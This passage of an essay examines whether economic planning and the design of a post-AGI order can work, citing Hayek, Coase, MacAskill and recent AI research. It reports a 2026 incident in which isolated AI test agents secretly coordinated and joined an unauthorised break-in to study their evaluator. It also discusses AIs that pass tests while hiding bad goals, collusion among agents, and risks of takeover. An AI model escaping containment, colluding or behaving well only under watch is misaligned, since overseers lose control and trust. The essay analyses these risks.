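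There is little to extrapolate for the man in the wheelchair. For the Walkman, the AI has to work out what people would want if they knew what owning one was like, and a mind that understood them well might get this right. The case of the woman with the job offer is harder. Suppose the AI simulates her decision 1,000 times, varying small things such as whether her mother rings that evening, and she accepts in 520 runs and declines in 480. Then there is no fact about what she "really" wants for the AI to act on. The spread is large by Yudkowsky's own measure, so the AI should leave the decision to her.

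More knowledge may not narrow the range of things a person might want. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that some knowledge comes only from living a certain life, and that one person can't hold all of it at once. Somebody who has tried city life can no longer know what it is like to grow up in an Amish community without having known anything else. If a better-informed version of her has to sample the possible lives one after another, the order may affect which she prefers, and the idea of full information doesn't determine which order is right.

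A sufficiently detailed simulation might include the act of choosing, so the planner would be running the process rather than skipping it. But then a simulated woman weighs the job against her mother, and it isn't obvious why her decision should bind the real woman, whose evening goes differently. A simulation that detailed might also be a person with interests of her own, a problem Yudkowsky raised in later writing.

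Whether extrapolation predicts people's choices or replaces them depends on what the planner does when its extrapolation and their choices disagree. A planner that treats its extrapolation as a forecast tells Fred that the diamond is in box B and lets him pick. If he still takes box A, perhaps because he has changed his mind about diamonds, the planner learns that it misjudged him. If it gives him box B regardless, because it thinks a wiser Fred would have wanted it, it can no longer learn from his choices that it was wrong. As a last safeguard, Yudkowsky considered giving one person a veto over the whole result but no say in the details. That might stop a catastrophe, but it would not tell the planner that Fred had wanted box A.

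## Planning an economy that contains other advanced AI systems

The workshops, investors and customers in the examples so far are human, so every improvement in the planner puts it further ahead of them. That stops being true if they have advanced AI systems of their own. One AI, or many copies of it, could also end up running every firm. The planner would then have no rivals to keep up with, but it couldn't learn from anyone outside it either.

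### A target that grows with the planner

Suppose a planner can evaluate a million new product designs a day, and human engineers come up with a thousand. If each of 10,000 firms then gets an AI that proposes 1,000 designs a day, the planner can evaluate only a tenth of the ten million designs. Making the planner's computers ten times faster would close the gap, but only if the firms' AIs didn't get the same speedup.

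The firms' AIs can also study the planner. A planner can catch a workshop that understates its capacity by checking its electricity use, but an AI that knows about this check can run the machines needlessly at night or buy a generator.

Perrier (2026) adds in *Post-AGI Economies* that advanced AI systems may copy, merge or split themselves and create new markets, so economists can no longer start from a fixed list of agents and goods. Pareto's economy of 100 people and 700 goods needed 70,699 equations. With twice as many people and goods, it would need 281,399. A computer could easily solve those too, but the lists might change again before anyone had carried out the plan.

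Finance provides some evidence of this effect. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 could predict stock returns from company news, but the returns became less predictable as more traders adopted language models. *Collective motion of predictive swarms* found something similar in a simulation of agents competing for a resource. A few agents that looked ahead did well among many that didn't, but when most of their competitors also looked ahead, the agents that looked ahead the most got less.

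### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Suppose a workshop's AI can buy steel from a north yard or a south yard and has no reason to prefer either. The planner forecasts which yard it will choose and raises the price there by 20 euros a tonne, because it expects the extra demand. The AI reads the price list and buys from the other yard. Every forecast the planner acts on is therefore wrong, even if the planner knows the AI's simple rule of buying from the cheaper yard.

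Keeping the forecast secret helps only if the AI can't work it out, and an AI as capable as the planner might. Koppl and Rosser (2002), in *All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind*, start from a story that the economist Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1920s. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty by train and can get off at Canterbury or go on to Dover. Whichever stop Holmes concludes is best, Moriarty can reach the same conclusion and expect him there. They argue that no computer can perfectly forecast an economy whose agents know the computer's forecasting program. Nguyen notes that this would hold even if the past completely determined the future.

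*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a more general proof. Bob is asked whether Alice will answer yes to her question, and Alice is asked whether Bob will answer no to his. If Bob is right, their answers match, and if Alice is right, they differ, so one of them must be wrong, however fast they think. The proof requires only that Bob can be asked any question regardless of what Alice is asked, and it would hold even in a finite universe without chaos.

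Wolpert's theorem rules out two independent minds that can each infallibly predict the other. It allows one mind to predict all the others, as long as none of them can predict it. A planner could be in that position if the agents around it were weaker, but could not rely on being in it if they were its equals.

### How much rough prediction is possible

A planner can often manage with much less than perfect prediction. Suppose 1,000 AIs buy steel from two yards, and some are closer to one yard than the other. If the planner announces that a share f will go to the northern yard, and sets prices accordingly, the share that actually goes there is 0.9 − 0.5f. A forecast of 80 per cent leads to 50 per cent going north, but a forecast of 60 per cent leads to 60 per cent. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that at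 least one forecast will match the outcome it produces whenever the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

The single workshop's response jumps from one yard to the other, so it is not continuous. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that even with such jumps, a forecaster can be right on average by randomising its forecasts and learning from the results. But those forecasts may be useless. In his example, an event is always one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or below, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster that always announces about 50 per cent will be right on average but no more informative than a coin toss. Announcing zero would make the outcome far more predictable, because the event would then happen only once in 100 times. So a planner that wants accurate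 forecasts has a reason to steer its equals too.

Sometimes even rough prediction fails. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, study a repeated game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins a prize if the coins match, the other wins if they differ, and neither knows how much the other values the prizes. A player who expects tails will respond to it, but an opponent who predicts that response will play heads instead. The players could break this cycle by choosing at random, but a perfectly rational player randomises only when she expects exactly the same payoff from both options, which almost never happens. So in almost every round, at least one player's forecast is badly wrong, whatever method the players use to learn.

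An outside observer might still see regular averages in this game. Those averages are enough for a planner deciding how much steel to send to a region, but not for one deciding which workshop to inspect while the workshop's AI tries to predict the decision.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a more hopeful result about equals. It proves that idealised agents can hold consistent beliefs about one another, and that some of their strategies settle to a point where no agent could gain more than a little by switching. This seems compatible with Foster and Young's result, which assumes that players always take the better option, however small the advantage. But a limit-computable procedure eventually reaches the right answer without ever indicating that it has done so, so it isn't much use to a planner that must act by a deadline.

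A planner can sometimes avoid having to predict what other agents will do. It could charge the same price at both yards, or order the workshop to buy in the north. Orders work well when the planner can monitor agents and check their excuses. A planner could therefore make its job easier by keeping everyone else's AI weak, but it would lose whatever stronger AIs would have invented.

Entrepreneurs can't perfectly predict their equals either. Markets can work without such predictions because a firm that guesses wrong can change its own plans without waiting for a new plan for the whole economy. The self-reference argument is therefore a good objection to a detailed plan fixed in advance, but a weaker one to a planner that keeps revising its plan.

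### Hayek on minds as complex as our own

Hayek reached a related conclusion in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book about psychology. He thought of the mind as a classifier, and argued that any classifier must be more complex than the things it classifies. For example, a machine that sorts gates by three yes-or-no features needs eight bins. He concluded that no mind can fully explain its own workings or another mind as complex as itself, and that it can at most understand the general principles.

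If Hayek's argument is right, it counts against planning a human economy only when the planner is about as complex as a human. A superintelligent planner might explain people fully, though they could not explain it. The argument also counts against a superintelligent planner whose economy contains its equals, because it would have to understand thousands of minds like its own at once.

A planner can predict some things without explaining them. An AI could predict what an exact copy of itself will do by giving the same inputs to a second copy, which needs to be only as complex as the first. The second copy would have to run on a faster computer to produce the answer in time, and a rival firm's AI is unlikely to give the planner a copy of itself.

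### Prices among AI agents

A planner that cannot inspect other AI systems as advanced as itself might still learn from the prices at which they trade. Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask in *An Economy of AI Agents* whether those prices would reflect what people want. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents each estimate what their owner would pay for a blue gate, and each is wrong by about 10 euros. If the errors are independent and as often too high as too low, the average estimate is off by about 30 cents. But if all the agents run on the same model and overestimate by 10 euros, the average is also 10 euros too high, and workshops make too many blue gates.

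Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme case, from a 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines copy themselves too readily, and nobody can reliably tell them from the others. In every stable outcome, machines produce only machines and human consumption falls to zero. The economy still has prices, but they no longer direct resources towards anything people want.

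AI agents may also be able to read one another's code. Two programs can then each cooperate on the condition that the other's code commits it to do the same. Equally capable agents could use this to make themselves predictable to one another when it suits them, for instance to keep prices high, without becoming more predictable to the planner. Hadfield and Koh also report that pricing algorithms have learned to collude in experiments without reading one another's code.

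In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the August meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Brunnermeier (2026) warns that prices may become harder to interpret. Economists usually assume that traders know different facts but describe the world in the same terms. An AI agent may act on concepts that people can't translate into their own, while understanding very well how people think. Brunnermeier calls this "asymmetric understanding". A firm that sees the price of tin rise might have no way to find out whether the rise will last, because it couldn't understand the AI traders' reasons.

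Brunnermeier presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and thinks AI's benefits to finance will probably outweigh the dangers. He suggests separate markets that people can fall back on, and simpler rules for central banks. He expects that only genuine randomness will keep a central bank unpredictable to traders, much as in the game with coins. An AI planner might read these prices better than people could, but two AI systems won't necessarily share the same concepts.

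Chen and colleagues describe two recent experiments in which AI agents traded for real people. In Project Deal, the same bicycle sold for 38 dollars when the seller's agent was Haiku, a smaller Claude model, and for 65 dollars when it was the larger Opus. One bicycle is weak evidence, but its price seems to have depended on the quality of the agent as well as the value of the bicycle. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. In Project Swap, agents traded books for 201 people. Measured by those people's own rankings, the trades scored 0.55 out of a possible 0.89. About 85 per cent of the shortfall arose because the agents had an imprecise picture of what the people they represented liked.

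Agents may also trade when they shouldn't. In simulated markets where sellers know more than buyers, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that some AI buyers kept returning even though they would have earned more by staying out. By returning, these buyers failed to give sellers the information about price that a person gives by walking away.

Markets between agents also need rules that nobody has agreed on yet. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists technical standards that let an agent access a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but finds no standard for deciding who gets the resource when several agents want it.

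### One firm that owns everything

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. He answered that markets and firms both cost something to use. A firm that buys on the market has to find suppliers and agree contracts, while a firm that does the work itself has to manage it, and managers make more mistakes as the firm grows. A firm should therefore expand until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the market.

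Suppose a market transaction costs 50 euros to arrange, while the nth transaction inside a firm costs 10 + n/100 euros. The firm stops growing at 4,000 transactions. If AI cuts all these costs by 90 per cent, the limit is still 4,000, because market transactions have become cheaper too. The firm grows only if AI cuts internal costs by a larger percentage than market costs. It has no limit if the cost of each additional internal transaction stops rising as the firm grows.

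Hadfield and Koh think AI might remove that limit. People communicate slowly and often dislike their work, but AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle design them not to shirk. They cite a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few huge firms in many industries.

Murray Rothbard saw another limit, which better management would not remove. Suppose a steel company digs its own ore at 95 euros a tonne while other mines sell it for 80. The company can see that it should close its mine and buy from the others. If it bought every mine, ore would have no market price, and any figure its accountants entered would be arbitrary. Rothbard argued that each good without an outside market leaves a gap in a firm's calculations. A firm that owned everything could not calculate at all, so Mises's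 argument against socialism would apply to it even if it were private.

Rothbard overstates the loss, because shadow prices could replace the part of the outside price that reflects known techniques and current needs. But the outside price might also have dropped to 70 euros because a rival had found a better way to dig. The steel company had never considered that method, so its shadow prices could not reflect it.

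### A single mind with one set of goals

Internal accounting prices would probably work better for a single AI than for any human company. The AI's copies would have no reason to hide what they could produce or to falsify forecasts, because a copy would gain nothing by undermining the plan they share. If the AI produced only for its own purposes, it would not have to discover anyone else's wants. It would resemble Mises's isolated farmer, who needs no market prices because he can survey the whole farm. If it produced for people, it would still have to learn what they wanted, and the accuracy of its accounting prices would be limited by how well it did so.

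The copies might not keep a single set of goals, however. Perrier suggests that an advanced AI may hold several sets of preferences and switch between them depending on the context, so that no single ranking explains all its choices. Suppose the copy that runs the foundry values a tonne of steel at 20 hours of labour, and the copy that runs the railway values it at 10. Each would gain, by its own valuation, if the railway gave the foundry a tonne in return for 15 hours. The AI would have no correct accounting price for steel until it settled which valuation to use, and if the copies settled it by trading, they would have started a market.

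Even a perfectly unified AI would have to learn some things by trial. It would have to run moulds until they cracked and wait years to see how a coating aged. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that nobody can predict their own future discoveries, because anyone who could would already have made them.

An AI planner would also have to guard against making the same mistake everywhere, since copies of it with the same blind spot could build the same flaw into every bridge in the country. A careful planner would therefore build some bridges to designs it considered slightly worse and watch how each kind held up.

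## What the two readings imply for designing a post-AGI order in advance

Nobody has a superintelligent planner yet, so people who now propose constitutions, treaties and income schemes for a world with advanced AI have only their own minds and the AI systems of 2026 to work with. A superintelligent planner could one day run thousands of trials, but it can't help people who have to write the rules before it exists.

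### What each designer is missing

The knowledge a designer needs may be uncomputed, meaning it follows from known facts but nobody has worked it out. It may be uncollected, meaning somebody else has it but the designer doesn't. It may be untried, meaning people can learn it only by trying something out. Or it may be unchosen, meaning people haven't yet faced the choice that would settle what they want. How much of this knowledge is missing depends on who the designer is.

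| Missing knowledge | Humans now | Humans advised by strong AI | A later superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomputed | A great deal | Little, if the question is well defined | Very little |
| Uncollected | A great deal | Mostly what people hide | What people hide, and what equally capable AIs hide |
| Untried | Nearly everything about life with advanced AI | The same, but with better forecasts and faster trials | Whatever nobody has attempted by then |
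| Unchosen | What people will want once work is optional | The same | Whatever choices people have not yet faced |

Strong AI advice helps most with the first two rows. An institution everyone has overlooked, like the scrapyard, belongs in the first row if the facts in its favor are already on record.

In the last two rows, much of the superintelligence's advantage comes from arriving later. By then, people may have lived alongside AI workers for years, and a human committee meeting at that point could read the record of those years too.

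### How far ahead informed people have seen

Forecasters have struggled to predict AI progress even 18 months ahead. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with events. Superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

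Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 94 per cent by September 2026. The biggest miss was on famous unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve something like a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

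Some people overestimated the pace of progress instead. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, describes AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65 per cent as fast as they had forecast, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. The scenario underestimated revenue, though. It had the largest AI company earning 38 billion dollars a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around 65 billion.

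Todd gives two reasons for his early errors. First, he treated a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 per cent as small, although on the curve these scores follow, it is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. A good adviser could have corrected that mistake. Second, he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and nobody could have computed the answer.

Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on output and employment. This is mildly reassuring for designers because it suggests they have some time. But all of these forecasts answered questions that somebody had already thought to ask, most of which specified a number and a date, while a designer also has to foresee the questions.

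AI may soon forecast better than any human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that a model could be trained to forecast by reading the historical record in order and predicting each year's events before reading about them. The model would get very good at predicting the kinds of change that history contains. It is hard to say whether this skill would carry over to a society unlike any in the record, and nobody could check until the predicted dates arrived.

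Designers can rely less on forecasts by tying rules to events. If governments had agreed in 2025 to meet once AI passed 90 per cent on FrontierMath, they would have met by September 2026. A date based on Todd's forecast would have had them meet around 2029. But somebody has to choose the right measure for such a trigger in advance, and companies may learn to keep their scores just below the threshold.

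### Dividing income

Most people now get their share of economic output through wages. Ruan points out that wages would stop providing that share reliably if machines did most of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that most income would then go to the owners of capital and land, and that ownership is already much more concentrated than income.

Part of the problem is arithmetic. Suppose an economy produces 50,000 euros per person and pays out 60 per cent of that, or 30,000 euros, as wages. If the wage share falls to 10 per cent, wages average 5,000 euros and owners receive 45,000. To replace the missing 25,000 with an equal payment to everybody, the government would have to take 56 per cent of the owners' income. But if output also triples, wages average 15,000 euros, owners receive 135,000, and the government needs only 11 per cent of the owners' income to bring the average back to 30,000.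 We can calculate both cases today, but we don't know which will apply. A designer can partly avoid this problem by promising people a share of output instead of an amount in euros.

It is much harder to know how people will live on such a payment. Ruan notes that work also gives people status, friends, bargaining power and a structure for their time. A town could pay 1,000 residents for two years and study what they did, but the residents would know the money was going to stop, and nearly everyone around them would still have a job. The trial also could not show whether people whose labour nobody needs would keep enough political power to defend the payment. That may be the most important question about the scheme, and people would learn the answer only after they had come to depend on the payment.

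### The standing of AI systems

Reasoning alone can rule out some proposals for giving AI systems rights before anyone tries them. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. Ten copies that doubled in number every day would outvote a million people after 17 days.

Observing AI systems may not settle whether they have experiences that matter morally. Companies have a commercial reason to build companions that act as if they had feelings, but they also have a reason to train systems to deny having feelings or to prefer serving people. A system's statements about itself therefore partly reflect what its developer wanted to sell. More observation would not help much without a better theory of consciousness.

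MacAskill and Moorhouse also see a safety trade-off in giving AIs rights. An AI that is allowed to own property and pursue its aims openly has less reason to deceive people or seize power, but it would start from a stronger position if it tried. Which effect is larger depends on how such systems behave once they have rights, and a society that misjudged this might be unable to take the rights back.

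### Who may copy or run them

Suppose an AI owes 10,000 euros, makes four copies of itself and shuts down. If the copies inherit nothing, the debt disappears. If each inherits all of it, they owe 40,000 in total, and the lender has a reason to encourage copying. A designer can work out by reasoning alone that the total should stay at 10,000, perhaps with all four jointly liable. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) raises the harder question of which rules for shared obligations would change what the copies do.

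Experiments can help more here than they could with human institutions, because AI agents can be copied, which lets a programmer run the same population under two sets of rules. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes comparing matched groups of agents under different rules. He describes a journal for AI research agents, called MoltJournal, where such rules could be tested. One rule he suggests would require operators to earn credits by reviewing other papers before submitting their own. He expects that it might lead to shallow reviews and collusion, and an experiment could measure how much.

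Human institutions also rely on reputation, which is of little use if an agent can return under a new name. Törnberg therefore wants to hold an identifiable person or organisation responsible for every agent. This seems right for now, though it would need revision if AI systems gained legal standing of their own.

The agents may not stay within the experiment. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, supposedly isolated from one another. According to Törnberg, they found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed their own conventions and division of labour. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, an outside company, to learn about the system that was evaluating them. The people who set the official rules had not planned for any of these conventions. Results from this year's agents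 may also not hold for next year's, so designers would have to keep repeating the experiments.

### What nobody may ever change

The case for making a rule permanent depends on how likely it is to be wrong and on how likely later generations are to scrap it by mistake. Let q be the chance that the rule is wrong, and r the chance that a later review would abolish it even though it was right. To keep things simple, assume that a review always repairs a bad rule and that losing a good rule is as harmful as keeping a bad one. A permanent rule then turns out badly with probability q, and a reviewable one with probability (1 − q)r. Permanence is better only if

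r > q/(1 − q).

If a designer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the income rule is wrong, permanence makes sense only if a review would scrap a good rule more than 25 per cent of the time. A ban on one person taking control of the whole government might have only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, so permanence would make sense even if a review would scrap a good ban just over 1 per cent of the time. This suggests that very few rules should be permanent, mainly those that somebody powerful would want to remove.

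The designer still has to guess q, and past designers have guessed badly. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that every generation has been sure what a perfect society looks like, and wrong in ways its descendants found obvious. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

Bad rules that were meant to be permanent used to last a few centuries at most, because officials died and their successors thought differently. With AI, such rules might last as long as the machines that enforce them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime that stores a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keeps replacing its workforce with fresh copies. They also expect that AI could enforce treaties that neither side could ever leave, even if both came to regret them.

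### Hayek against designing AI safety

Some writers conclude from arguments like these that governments should not try to design AI safety at all. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, argued this in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (September 2026). He opposes moratoria under global treaties, compulsory "kill switches", nationalisation of leading AI companies and licensing modelled on drug approval. He compares the debate about alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values) to the old debate about socialist calculation. In his view, alignment is not an equation that anyone can compute, and people who treat it as one will end up defending authoritarian control. He quotes Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture, which warned against the "pretence of knowledge", and asks whose values AI should follow and who has the authority to impose them.

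*Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, makes a narrower argument about the United States. It argues that people should ask whether either Washington or the states have the knowledge, incentives or capacity to regulate AI before asking which of them should.

Thierer's argument works well against an agency that would have to decide, one by one, which of thousands of AI products were worth the risk. It is weaker against a temporary moratorium, because a government can stop something for six months without knowing what should replace it. His question about values also applies to AI companies. A company that trains a model for millions of users has to decide how the model should behave, and it makes that decision centrally whether or not a government is involved.

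Hayek accepted designing rules in advance but opposed designing results. In 1979 he published a model constitution, with an assembly whose members would serve for fifteen years so that they would not have to please voters. He thought people could judge a general rule, such as one about who is liable for harm, without knowing what everyone would do under it. Much of what AI policy needs may be rules of this kind.

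Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, approaches the issue from the left. STICERD's *Socialism after AI* (2026), the announcement of a lecture he gave in London, describes a shift in the argument from calculation to experimentation. Morozov asks who controls the systems through which societies learn and create. That is a good question for Thierer too, because discovery by trial and error needs many people able to try things, and a handful of companies own the most capable AI.

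### Postponing the decision

If people don't know enough to design a good order, they could put off the design until they do. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and debates what kind of future it wants. In 2018 MacAskill suggested that 10 billion people might spend 10,000 years on it. Torges (2026) observes in *How long is the long reflection?* that by 2026 Forethought was writing that it might not take very long, because superintelligent AI could do much of the thinking. Torges has the impression that some people in the field now consider weeks or months possible.

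Torges thinks this confuses two kinds of reflection. AI can greatly speed up learning, where there are facts to find, but not what he calls becoming, in which people change what they value. Suppose an AI simulates a man many times and reports that after years of reflection he would give up his desire for revenge. The report may give him something to think about, but he still wants revenge because he hasn't had the experiences that would change his mind.

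Torges's distinction closely matches the one between mere calculation and untried or unchosen knowledge, and he seems right that a forecast of a person's future values doesn't bind that person now. But he may underrate how quickly people can change. A single conversation sometimes alters what a person cares about, and AI could make good conversations very common. It could also make manipulation common, and Torges says people will have to learn to tell the two apart.

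*Viatopia* proposes that, in the meantime, society aim for a waystation from which it could reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Society could seek wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war, which would be useful for almost any goal. MacAskill rejects utopianism, which picks an ideal society and heads for it. He also rejects what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, which solves the most urgent problems one at a time, because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will need some way to rank them.

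MacAskill's waystation fits the discovery reading well because it requires designers to know much less. But nobody knows how to build some of the items on his list, such as debates in which better arguments reliably win. Other items are in tension, since he wants to keep many futures possible and also to make the waystation stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests how a short delay could grow into a long one. The leading country might pause AI development for a month and use that time to decide whether it needs another. Or it might call a world convention with one month to write a constitution. The delegates could adopt a temporary one for a year, then renegotiate it with better AI advice. Each decision about how long to wait would then draw on more knowledge than the one before.

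However, a chain of short pauses is easy to break. If each monthly renewal has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the chance that the pause lasts a full year is 0.9¹¹, or about 31 per cent. The same essay describes how the process could serve a bad government. Leaders who can hold power for 10 years might use the time to secure another 20, and then another 40, an effect it calls "lock-in escape velocity". People who agree to a temporary authority therefore need to consider how it could extend its own term.

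### What cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people should leave some problems to later AI. Searching by hand for drugs that an AI may find in a few years has limited value. But a small group might use AI to seize a country before anyone has an AI that could prevent it, and if the group then controlled the superintelligence, nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Early rules can also last a long time. The last major agreement on outer space has remained nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying large-scale mining and settlement in space, because whoever got there first could gain up to a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth and outgrow every rival without a war. Forethought's *Better Futures* classes such measures, along with explicitly temporary commitments, as ways to keep options open. Governments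 would have to agree on a delay now to keep this decision open.

Some agreements are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a country has a one-in-five chance of winning the race to superintelligence and taking everything, and the value it gets from resources grows with their square root. If having all the world's resources is worth 1 to it, a guaranteed fifth is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.20. It should therefore sign an agreement to share, and so should its rivals. Once it has won, however, sharing would reduce its value from 1 to 0.45. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to make such agreements before anyone knows who will win. Governments would also need a way to hold the winner to the agreement, which may be harder.

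The discovery reading usually counsels waiting, because more knowledge is on its way. In this case the new knowledge would destroy the agreement.

### Leaving the design to a later AI

People could also build a superintelligence and ask it to design the order. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a version of this idea indirect normativity. People specify a process for the AI to work out what is good, rather than writing down the answer themselves. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is one such process. This approach is attractive because, of the designers in the table, the later AI is missing the least.

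An AI can't start designing a post-AGI order without a goal. Suppose it finds two possible orders. In the first, incomes average 100 and the poorest group gets 20, while in the second they average 80 and the poorest group gets 60. The AI may know these figures exactly and still have no reason to prefer either order until somebody tells it what counts, or how to find out what counts. If the answer is "whatever people would want on reflection", somebody still has to say which people and what sort of reflection. Torges makes the same point about a single person. Before an AI can help him, he has to choose whether it will serve his present values, serve the values he would come to hold, or follow moral truths he may dislike.

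Delegating the design to an AI therefore leaves the choice of its initial goals to humans now, the designers who know the least, and that choice may be the least reversible. They can make it less demanding by building an AI that accepts correction, so that its goals can be changed later. But they would then have to know that the AI would still accept correction once it was far more capable than they were.

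People would also have to remain able to correct it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which people have lost so much expertise that rebuilding it would cost more than any institution would pay. A right of appeal may not prevent this. If AI systems audit the decisions and appeals almost never succeed, the procedure can reassure people while they hand over still more decisions.

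### When one failure is final

Everything the discovery reading recommends assumes that people survive their mistakes. The casting firm went bankrupt, and the steel firm and everybody else learned from it. Cosmos Institute argues against planning on the grounds that an entrepreneur who is wrong loses his own capital, while a society that gives up its price system makes an irreversible bet. That bet has not always been irreversible, since the countries of eastern Europe rebuilt their price systems after 1989, though with great hardship. But a superintelligent planner might be much harder to remove than a communist party.

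British road safety shows how societies can learn from mistakes they survive. The investor Marc Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with the nineteenth-century British laws that made a man with a red flag walk ahead of every vehicle. In *The red flag (not that one)*, John Q (2026) describes what happened after Britain repealed them. The speed limits that followed were widely ignored, and Parliament scrapped them in 1931, a mistake that led to thousands of deaths. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, most of them pedestrians and cyclists. A limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas came back in 1935, this time with serious enforcement, and deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year. After decades of further improvements, they are now below 2,000 a year.

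Some researchers think a mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody alive to correct it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the dangers of AI for more than two decades. The institute expects that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would pursue the wrong goals and cause human extinction. *The Problem* also quotes a lower estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who thought a 10 per cent chance of extinction within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments.

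If there is a substantial risk that a superintelligence would cause human extinction, the discovery reading is weak as practical advice. It explains well why nobody knows how a superintelligence would behave, but then recommends finding out by trial. Suppose each launch of a new system carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. The chance of surviving 100 launches is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Survivors would see 100 successes and no failures, exactly as they would if the risk had been 3 per cent or zero. Markets avoid this problem because other firms survive a bankruptcy and can learn from it, which would be impossible after an extinction.

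The objection counts equally against Thierer, who relies on trial and error to deal with dangers as they appear, and against a planner that runs its own trials. It also weakens the argument that people should let an order emerge because they can't design one, since an emergent order can also contain the fatal mistake.

### Learning without the final failure

People do learn about deadly things without dying of them. Engineers test parts of a reactor separately, study near misses and work out from theory what would happen if the cooling stopped. AI developers can similarly raise the capability of their systems in small steps, test each one under restraint and stop when something goes wrong. The July break-in was a near miss because it showed that supposedly isolated agents could organise themselves, and it did far less harm than a more capable group might have done. Matched groups of agents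 could provide many more such lessons.

This is a serious reply, and it is enough for most dangers. But a test is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real case, and no number of slow tests would have shown that the casting moulds crack at full speed. Similarly, an AI that is too weak to take control may behave well because it has good goals or because it has no chance of succeeding. Both kinds would pass every test given before they were able to take control. Researchers may be able to narrow the gap by examining how systems work internally, which would give them evidence before the behaviour appears. Nobody yet knows how well this will work on systems more capable than the researchers.

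Stopping before the dangerous step avoids the problem only as long as everyone stops. A pause also does harm, because sick people go without treatments that AI might have found, and Andreessen believes any slowdown will lead to deaths. But treatments can usually still be found later, even if they may come too late for today's patients, whereas extinction is permanent. That difference is a good reason to demand more evidence before an irreversible step than before an ordinary one, even from people who doubt that extinction is likely.

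### What people can fix in advance

Even if the discovery reading is entirely right, designers can write rules that protect people's ability to find out and change course. They don't need to know which income scheme is best to require that several regions try different ones, and that people may move between them. If one scheme fails, its failure stays local and the others can learn from it. (This works for income. It would not contain a superintelligence, which could cross a border as easily as the July agents got out of their test.)

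Designers can also guarantee some things that nearly every order would need. People will want food, shelter and safety from violence under any arrangement, so guaranteeing a minimum of each requires no trial, although setting the exact level does. Designers can also forbid any person, company or AI from taking sole control of the army and police, because almost nobody would want that unless they expected to be in charge. MacAskill and Moorhouse think virtually all Americans might agree to such a rule today, and that it will be harder to pass once people can see who would gain without it.

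An end date is the natural precaution for most other rules, but designers have to decide what happens if it arrives and nobody can agree on a replacement. If a temporary constitution expires, the strongest party will do as it likes. If it stays in force until people agree on another, whoever benefits from it can block every alternative and make it permanent. A better default might keep only the basic guarantees and the ban on sole control, so that everyone loses something by refusing to negotiate.

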